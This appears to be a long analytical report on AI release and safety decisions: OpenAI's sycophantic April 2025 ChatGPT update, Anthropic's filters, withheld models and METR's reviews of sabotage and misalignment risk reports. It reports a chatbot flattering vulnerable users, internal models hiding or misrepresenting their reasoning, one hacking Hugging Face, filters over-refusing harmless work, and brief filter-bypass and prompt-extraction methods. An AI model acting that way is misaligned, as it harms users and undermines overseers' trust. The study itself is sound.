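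### A fake device

Nobody knew the right answer in any of those three comparisons. GAO's investigators solved this problem by inventing a study that no careful committee should have approved, as Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research*.

The investigators made up a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They called the device Adhesiabloc, according to PharmaTimes' *IRB system flaws exposed at US Congressional hearing*, and it matched several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk products. They kept parts of the protocol vague and sent it to three IRBs that reviewed studies for outside companies.

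Two IRBs asked such thorough questions that the investigators gave up. One had noticed a mention of animal tests and wanted to see the results. Staff or members at these two later called the proposal "awful", "junk" and the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third IRB decided that the device was "probably very safe" and unanimously approved the proposal after minor edits. The investigators had falsely told it that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and it hadn't checked this claim, which it could have done by searching the FDA's public database.

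ProPublica reported that the third IRB was Coast, the company that had refused one of 356 proposals. Coast said afterwards that it had relied too much on its members' professional credentials. It stopped reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and later closed.

The investigators also set up a fake IRB, with a website and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!". A real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. The health department registered the fake IRB and accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company without speaking to anyone at either.

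Unlike the neonatal experiment, this test showed who had made the mistake, but not how common such mistakes are. Even if the three IRBs had been chosen at random, the result would be consistent with a failure rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. The investigators instead chose IRBs that asked for less paperwork at the start, and these may also have been less careful.

Coast's business model is a likely reason for its failure. It was an independent IRB, paid by the companies whose studies it judged, and its revenue more than doubled between 2004 and 2008, to $9.3 million. An IRB like this has a strong reason to be too lenient, because a company that gets a refusal can take its next study elsewhere. But the fees don't make careful review impossible, since the two IRBs that caught the fake were also independent. Independent IRBs' share of reviews of experimental drug studies rose from 25% in 2012 to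 48% in 2021, according to GAO.

Regularly sending fake studies to IRBs would be an inexpensive way to find the careless ones, and GAO lists mock protocols among the measures the agencies could try. AI developers could test their own safety reviewers in much the same way. However, a test that uses only dangerous fakes rewards excessive caution, because an IRB that refused everything would pass. The agencies would also need to send sound studies and count how many the IRBs refused or held up for months over the wording of a form.

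## OpenAI's flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that something was wrong with the new version, but the test results looked good. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, a week after the release, explains how the company decided to release the update.

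Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. For this update, it added a rating based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the combined changes in the update weakened the influence of its main rating, which had been limiting sycophancy.

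The hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation may have made the flattery worse. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted them and found an instruction to "match the user's vibe".

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and users started complaining right away. One had mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Another told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). OpenAI changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

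### What OpenAI checked

OpenAI had put the update through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough to go on to users |
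| A/B test (some users get the new version and others keep the old one) | Thumbs up or down, preferences between two answers, and how much people used ChatGPT | Users liked it |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it at length | Some said it felt slightly off |

None of these checks tested specifically for sycophancy. The update had good results, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers"; it chose to launch.

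A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), makes the warning look stronger. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Staff had made many versions of the update, and one called HH did best in the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. But the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and praised users too extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

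OpenAI's own account is that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if testers weren't required to check for sycophancy but some noticed it anyway. Whether they named the problem matters because overruling a vague unease is easier to excuse than overruling people who had correctly identified what was wrong.

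### Why good results were weak evidence

OpenAI's tests couldn't distinguish a sycophantic model from a sound one, so a stricter pass mark wouldn't have helped. Yet its published rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI did test for some other kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, but mostly to track progress rather than to block launches.

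The A/B test was especially poor evidence because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it by measuring users' approval. The model could have done well whether it had become more helpful or only more flattering.

People coming back more often also wasn't clearly a good sign. In March 2025, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published research that included a month-long study of 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't show that heavy use harms anyone. But it was a reason to find out why people were coming back before counting their return as a success.

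A small A/B test is also unlikely to detect serious harm to a few people. In a later sample of conversations, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. At that rate, a test on 10,000 people would include about seven such users. Even if the update seriously harmed all seven, the average score would hardly change, and some of them might give it a thumbs-up.

In a comment on OpenAI's account of the update, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that the company's biggest miss was letting its automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks (Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). That seems right, and the mistake is worse because the test results didn't contradict the testers, since none of the tests measured what the testers were worried about.

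The testers had no score to cite, and apparently no power to stop the launch. It isn't clear who did have that power, and Georgetown Law wants OpenAI to say, among other things, who authorised the release. ziyunli's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a Wall Street Journal article saying that some staff had already warned that relying too much on users' preferences in training could make a model unsafe. Engineers kept relying on those preferences because GPT-4o was so popular.

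It's harder to say whether OpenAI also accepted too much risk, because it hasn't published any risk estimate from before the launch.

### Would holding the update have looked like a mistake?

Almost any change in tone will bother some testers, so OpenAI couldn't sensibly cancel every update that felt off to one of them. How seriously it should have taken the warning depends on how often its testers had complained about updates that turned out to be fine.

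Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault that the other tests can't detect, and testers flag 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones as worrying. Out of 1,000 updates, they would flag 30 of the 50 faulty ones and about 143 of the 950 sound ones, so an update they flagged would have a 17% chance of being faulty. That is above the 5% threshold from the earlier examples, so OpenAI should hold the update. If the testers flagged half the sound updates, the chance would be only 6%, and the decision would be close.

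Short of cancelling the update, OpenAI could have delayed it by a week or two to test for sycophancy while users kept the old version. Georgetown Law points to public sets of test questions that the company could have used. These might not have caught the problem, since many such tests check whether a model changes its answer to fit a user's opinion, and HH's most obvious fault was extravagant praise. But the delay would have done little harm, and staff could have written some questions of their own, such as asking the model to assess a bad business idea like a soggy cereal cafe.

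Inside the company, though, a delay would probably have looked needless, because the update had passed its tests and users preferred it. If OpenAI had held it for a month and toned it down, the public would never have seen the flattery, and the product team might have remembered only that a few colleagues had blocked a popular update because of a feeling.

After the study of heavy users, safety researchers at OpenAI also suggested that ChatGPT encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. They weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and badly designed. OpenAI didn't take up the idea until months later, after reports of serious harm to some users.

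### What one bad result can show

OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call", but a reasonable decision can turn out badly. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Because of this hindsight bias, a tester's remark that something felt "slightly off" sounds much more alarming now than it probably did in April 2025.

By 2 May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. If each had a 5% chance of being harmful, there would be a 23% chance that at least one was harmful, so one bad update doesn't show that OpenAI's threshold was too high. Two would be stronger evidence, since the chance of that is only about 2%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote after the launch that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. But this isn't proof either, because updates that share training methods can share a fault, which makes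 two bad ones more likely than 2%.

The best case against the decision rests on two mistakes, and it would hold even if HH had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before launch, although it had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". It also treated users' approval as reassurance about a model that it had trained to win their approval.

### The version OpenAI went back to

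After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to a version from late March that staff called GG, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was sycophantic too. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. In its 2 May account, OpenAI described the restored version only as having "more balanced responses".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The update was available for only a few days and shouldn't be blamed for all of these cases. Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, weeks before the update came out. Cases collected by journalists also can't show how many of these people would have had a crisis without ChatGPT.

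They do suggest that the most visible failure wasn't the most harmful one. HH was so absurd that users complained within hours, and OpenAI acted within days. GG was milder and stayed in use for months. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a very rare problem could have affected many thousands of them.

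### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to let problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality block a launch. Most importantly, it promised to block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", such as testers' unease, even when A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI has kept its promise about tests. In August 2025, its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for people on the free version and 75% for paying customers. That October, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard safety tests.

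Bad behaviour by a model can now stop a launch too. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it scored poorly on alignment tests, as Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. These tests included some for deception, which OpenAI also ran in 2025, when it did not usually let the results block a launch.

But that decision was easier than the one in April 2025, because OpenAI had bad test results to justify it. There is no public example of OpenAI stopping a launch when the numbers looked good and only the testers were worried. That is weak evidence that it never happens, since a company has little reason to announce that it delayed an update because of a hunch.

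The testers' position may have become weaker. In August 2025 OpenAI moved the Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers, into the larger group that trains its models after their initial training, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*. This could help them fix problems before a launch decision, but it also means they report to the head of the group whose work they may need to criticise. In 2026 OpenAI also moved its safety staff into its research organisation, and The Next Web describes a similar disagreement over whether early involvement is worth the loss of independence.

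The pressure to please users has continued. Some people found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

More evidence about the original decision may come out through the courts and state governments. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and on how it keeps users coming back, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records could show what the Model Behavior team wrote in its Slack channel before the launch, and who read it.

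## AI models that were held back or released with extra safeguards

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs, but kept the full version private because people might use it to produce fake news (Synced, 2019). Critics accused OpenAI of being too careful. It first published a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), then larger ones. In August, it said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plans for the full one, which had 1.5 billion. It released the full version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of this staged release, says the gaps between releases gave it time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

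Many academics who worked on language models disapproved of OpenAI's decision to hold back the full GPT-2 model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised their complaints, including that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI just wanted publicity. For nine months, most outsiders couldn't study or use the full model.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but until then the public had only had the smaller versions. Those were a reasonable guide to the full model, because people gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI could also have missed some misuse, since machine-written propaganda is hard to recognise. Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, and OpenAI considered that too unreliable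 to use alone.

Other developers had released larger language models since August, so OpenAI's last few months of waiting probably prevented little harm. It kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes work. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

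### Google's unreleased chatbot

In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Google employees asked their bosses whether the company had missed its chance. Google had a chatbot, LaMDA, but hadn't made it public. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that Google had to move "conservatively". The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reported that they worried about "reputational risk" and about answers that sounded right but were wrong. Gizmodo reported that they thought Google had more to lose from mistakes than a small startup.

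A chatbot's wrong answer does a user the same harm whichever company made the chatbot, but it may do more damage to Google than to a startup. Google may therefore have accepted the right amount of risk for its shareholders but too little for the public. It may also have had commercial reasons to wait. In TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, the software executive Aaron Levie points out that people who get a direct answer have less need to click around the web, and so less need for Google.

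Google launched a test version of a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023 (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). This doesn't prove that Google's earlier caution was a mistake, because after ChatGPT's release, waiting meant losing customers to OpenAI. Releasing a chatbot had also become less risky for Google's reputation, since, as TheWrap predicted, ChatGPT would draw much of the criticism and people would learn from it to distrust chatbots' answers.

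### Extra protections for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities requires a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that can "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic must also apply these protections if it hasn't yet shown that a model is far enough below that threshold.

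Anthropic hadn't shown that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold for ASL-3 protections, so in May 2025 it launched the model with those protections while it kept testing. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why. Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic also wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them, and to start learning from any mistakes in them. It released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 with only its ordinary protections, because that model hadn't come close to the threshold.

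The main new protection was a set of filters, separate AI models that read requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to make the model harder to steal.

Adding filters does much less harm than withholding a safe model, so filters are worth using even when the model is much less likely to be dangerous. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would do 1,900 units of harm and withholding a safe one would do 100. Anthropic should withhold the model only if the chance that it is dangerous is above 5%. If filters do 1 unit of harm and prevent half the harm from a dangerous model, they are worth adding once that chance is above about 0.1%. Anthropic could therefore doubt that Opus 4 was dangerous and still be right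 to add filters.

### Wrongly blocked requests

Anthropic expected the filters to block some legitimate requests. By September 2025 it had cut these false alarms to a tenth of the level it first described and half the level at Opus 4's launch, according to *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*. An early research version had refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. If that was the level Anthropic first described, the filters wrongly blocked about one request in 1,300 when Opus 4 came out. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system from Anthropic researchers that flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial.

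The burden on scientists is much larger than these averages suggest. The early filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions in a standard exam set but 26% of those in a graduate-level set, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). If one request in 1,000 is about advanced biology and the filters block a fifth of those, the overall block rate rises by only 0.02 percentage points, even if the product is nearly useless for some biologists. Anthropic later made each mistake less disruptive by letting users continue a blocked conversation with Sonnet 4.

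*BioFirewall* (August 2026), an outside test, measured both kinds of error. In the test, three newer Claude models were asked to judge whether biological sequences were hazardous, and the paper reports how often they declined.

| Model | Toxins declined | Harmless sequences declined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

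Haiku 4.5 passed every toxin as safe, though it would look ideal if judged only on needless refusals. Sonnet 5 declined nearly six times as many harmless sequences as Opus 4.8 and slightly more toxins, though the difference in toxins could be due to chance. If one sequence in 100 were a toxin, Sonnet 5 would decline about 480 more harmless sequences than Opus 4.8 for each additional toxin it declined. The models' own training may have caused some of these refusals, so the figures don't measure the filters alone.

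### Did the filters prevent anything?

The filters make misuse harder. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an early version and obtained an answer to the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got answers to all eight, and they needed 50 hours on average, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The released filters were smaller and aimed for fewer false alarms, so they could have been weaker. But in automated tests, a version close to release blocked 98.3% of a set of past attacks, compared with 93.1% for an earlier system.

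Cunningham and colleagues later found ways around the older filters, such as scattering pieces of a dangerous question through computer code. Their newer system checks each answer together with the request that prompted it. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. It also flagged ordinary traffic less often than the early version, so better technology both improved safety and reduced needless refusals.

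None of this shows that anyone would have built a weapon with Opus 4's help. Anthropic called the risk "not yet empirically established" and said nobody could put a well-grounded number on it. If no attack happens, it may be because the filters prevented one or because none would have happened anyway.

Waiting longer doesn't help much in judging whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 10% chance each year of contributing to an attack without filters and a 1% chance with them. After a year with filters and no attack, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only from 50% to 49.7%. Even without filters, a year with no attack would lower it only to 47.4%.

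Researchers can learn more about whether a model needed extra safeguards from experiments than from a year without incidents. They can give two groups of novices a harmless task that resembles part of the dangerous work, let only one group use the model, and compare how far each gets. Anthropic could also have experts review a sample of blocked requests to see how many came from people who seemed to be planning serious harm.

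### Models for selected users

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, to give the software industry time to prepare. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Anthropic had announced no plans for a commercial release at the time.

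The benefit of this delay is easier to measure than the benefit of the biological filters. If a partner fixed a flaw before the public got a similar model, the delay may have prevented an attack. Someone could count these fixes and check how many of the flaws were later targeted by attackers on computers that hadn't been updated.

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with new filters. The filters pass risky requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but admitted that the filters were "still stricter than would be ideal". It had accepted more false alarms so it could release the model sooner. Selected users got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some filters off. OpenAI also gives only vetted users unrestricted access to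 its models for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either new model. Its letter gave no details of the security concern, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that Anthropic understood the concern to be a possible way around Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, which it considered narrow. Because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

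Accountants and novelists also lost access to the model for almost three weeks because of a concern about hacking. Much of that loss was needless, even if the government was right about the flaw. A way to check users' nationality, or to switch off only the cybersecurity functions, might have prevented it.

### Models kept inside the company

By November 2026, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted much more caution. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden or misrepresented their reasoning. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

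These sources have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. But worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a journalist, so the article can't show what share of staff agree. Several of the sources also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It also said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. The replies Mills quotes contain no estimate of the risk.

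Anthropic is right that withholding a model removes only some of the danger. Customers can't misuse a model they don't have, but it can still do damage while employees use or test it. Unreleased models have already caused serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review that begins shortly before release would come too late to prevent such incidents.

A company that withholds a model from release can still gain some of its benefits by using it internally, for example in mathematical research. Withholding therefore sacrifices less than it first appears to, though the company then decides who benefits.

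### Learning from a rival's release

When a company holds a model back and a competitor releases a similar one, the competitor's experience gives some idea of what would have happened if the first company had released its own. The comparison works best if the two models have similar abilities, safeguards and users, and if the feared harm would appear quickly and be easy to notice. ChatGPT was a fairly good test of Google's worry about wrong answers, because users could find them within days. If a million people use a rival's chatbot and none of them suffers a harm that would certainly have come to light, the true rate of that harm is probably below three in a million.

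Slow harms are harder to learn about this way. The mental health crises that journalists linked to ChatGPT in 2025 came more than two years after its launch, so Google couldn't have ruled them out by watching ChatGPT's first few months.

A rival's release provides almost no evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. In the earlier example, even if five similar models had each been available without filters for a year and no attack had occurred, the chance of danger would fall only from 50% to 37%.

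If OpenAI gives a hacking model only to vetted customers and nothing goes wrong, Anthropic learns little about whether it would be safe to give one to everybody. Anthropic's own caution could also make a rival's release look safer than it would otherwise have been. If Anthropic's partners spend two months fixing software and a rival then releases a similar model without incident, the delay may look needless because the fixes prevented the harm.

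Holding a model back can do less good once a rival has released a similar one. Suppose that withholding a safe model does 1 unit of harm and releasing a harmful one does 19. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the model is harmful is above 5%. If attackers could already do 80% of that damage with a rival's model, a second release would add only 3.8 units of harm, and the threshold would rise to about 21%. That reasoning is sound for one company acting alone, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

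## Anthropic's risk reports and the outside reviews of them

When a harm is rare, a developer can learn more by having someone check the reasoning behind its safety decisions than by waiting to see whether the harm happens. Anthropic began publishing such reasoning in October 2025, in risk reports that describe how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, how likely the company thinks this is, and why. In five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but often thought the company's argument was too weak to support the conclusion.

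### A practice run in 2025

Anthropic's safety policy committed it to explaining in writing how any future model above a certain level of capability might pursue harmful goals of its own, and how Anthropic had reduced that risk. No model had reached that level, but Anthropic wanted to practise, so Samuel Bowman, Misha Wagner, Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which was mainly about Claude Opus 4. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote an internal review for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which had much the same role as a bank's second line.

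The report covered nine ways a model could set up a later catastrophe, such as planting flaws in code to help a future model or distorting decisions inside a government. Anthropic gave three general reasons for thinking all nine unlikely. Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it couldn't reliably hide what it had done on such tasks, and it probably had no stable dangerous goals. Anthropic didn't think these reasons were enough, so it also examined each of the nine separately. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

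METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR, an outside reviewer, checked Anthropic's report. METR started in August with the uncensored report and soon received a draft of the internal review. It also saw samples of test data and the evidence behind an earlier ruling about Opus 4's capabilities. It then gave Anthropic a list of assumptions that its assessment would depend on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one.

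Anthropic had said that its training put only negligible pressure on the reasoning that Opus 4 writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to write reasoning that looks innocent. METR was allowed to ask follow-up questions, and when it asked for details about this claim, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

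METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, to check whether theirs would match. It managed to interview only one, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The method is good, but one interview is very little evidence.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant, even though METR had added some new ones. METR thought none of the issues would change the conclusion. It worried most that Opus 4 might have harmful aims that Anthropic's tests wouldn't reveal, though it considered this unlikely. Bowman and colleagues write that the two reviews led them to substantially revise their account of the dangers and supported changes in how Anthropic trains its models.

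Both reviews endorsed Anthropic's rating. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR had a draft of the internal review while writing its own. By contrast, the 12 British ethics committees that judged the neonatal trial worked separately, so the nine that approved it did so independently. METR could have recorded its own verdict before reading the internal review, then used that review to check for anything it had missed.

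### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating stayed at "very low" in February 2026 and rose to "low" in August.

| What Anthropic assessed | Anthropic's rating | METR on the rating | METR on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4, October 2025 | Very low | Agreed | Mostly adequate |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Very low | Agreed | Several weak parts |
| Automated research, February 2026 | Very low | Agreed | Inadequate |
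| Misalignment, August 2026 | Low | Tended to agree | Far from adequate |
| Automated research, August 2026 | Low | Agreed | Models may already have passed a warning threshold |

In its review of the report on Opus 4.6, METR mentioned some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's main alignment tests hadn't caught, and suspected there was more. It still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without any major incident or dramatic new ability coming to light.

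In its February report on the danger of AI taking over research and development from people, Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarised the results. METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of what people had learned since the release, including from METR's own tests. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

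In both cases, METR agreed partly because of evidence that didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. So METR's reviews support the view that Opus 4.6 was safe enough, but they don't show that Anthropic had good reason to think so at the time. A few weeks of use after release is decent evidence that a model can't do some task, since users would probably have noticed if it could. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, and there is no such evidence for a model the company uses only internally.

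The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and described the situation on 15 July. It focused on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The argument about misalignment had grown to eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe problems Anthropic doesn't know about are very unlikely, and that Anthropic's list of dangers is good enough. The report also included Claude's review of the assessment, though Claude isn't an independent judge of whether Claude is dangerous.

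Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment to "low", although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The rating alone doesn't show whether it rose because the danger had grown or because the assessors had become less sure. The new report covered more capable models than the February one, so some increase would be unsurprising even if Anthropic's safety work was as good as before.

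### Agreeing with the answer but not the argument

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

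The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The second criticism is more serious, because a rating of "low" isn't evidence of low risk if the company would have given the same rating when the risk was high.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

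People often accept a conclusion but reject the argument for it. A loan officer who never checks anyone's income will still be right about most borrowers, because most borrowers repay. The bank would be wrong to conclude that the officer is good at judging loans, and it would discover the mistake in a recession, when more borrowers default.

Much of the reassurance in the August report depends on Anthropic having looked for serious problems and not found them. That is weaker evidence if the models could have hidden the problems. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and that safe models always pass the tests. If dangerous models are bad at hiding their goals, the tests might catch 90% of them, and a pass would reduce the chance of danger from 10% to 1.1%. If they are good at hiding their goals, the tests might catch only 20%, and a pass would reduce the chance only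 to 8.2%. A pass looks the same in both cases, so a developer that keeps using the same tests on more capable models could keep getting the same result even as it becomes weaker evidence of safety.

An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited also weakens as models become more capable. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous goals, a 1% chance that it is capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1%. If the next model has a 30% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk is 3%. The safety staff would have done their work as well as before, but the earlier risk would have been low mostly because the model was unlikely to be capable enough, and the company is working hard to make its models more capable.

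This is why METR's criticism matters even if its best guess about July was correct. Anthropic needs good evidence about its models' goals and its own safeguards before the models are capable enough to be dangerous. If it waits until then, it will have to make decisions about a dangerous model using methods that seemed reliable only because nothing was at stake in earlier uses.

The criticism has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic may have had better evidence that it left out, in which case its decision might have been justified even though the report was inadequate. Still, a report meant to justify a conclusion should include the evidence for it, and outside reviewers can hardly give credit for evidence they haven't been shown.

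Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR made only minor wording changes, clarifications and some changes to its methodology, none of which altered its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing a harsh review to come out, but if it had vetoed a harsher one, the public might never have known.

### More access for METR, less evidence for everyone else

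On 15 October, five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team the kind of access employees have. Jurkovic and colleagues began their review under the earlier terms and didn't have this access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between how well a company and outside evaluators understand the company's systems. METR publishes its conclusions without the public having to see information that is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals.

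The two documents METR published on 5 November show what this can achieve. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and a large amount of unpublished data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So the two disagreed about the threshold, although both called the risk low. An early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low, and a company that notices it late has less time to prepare.

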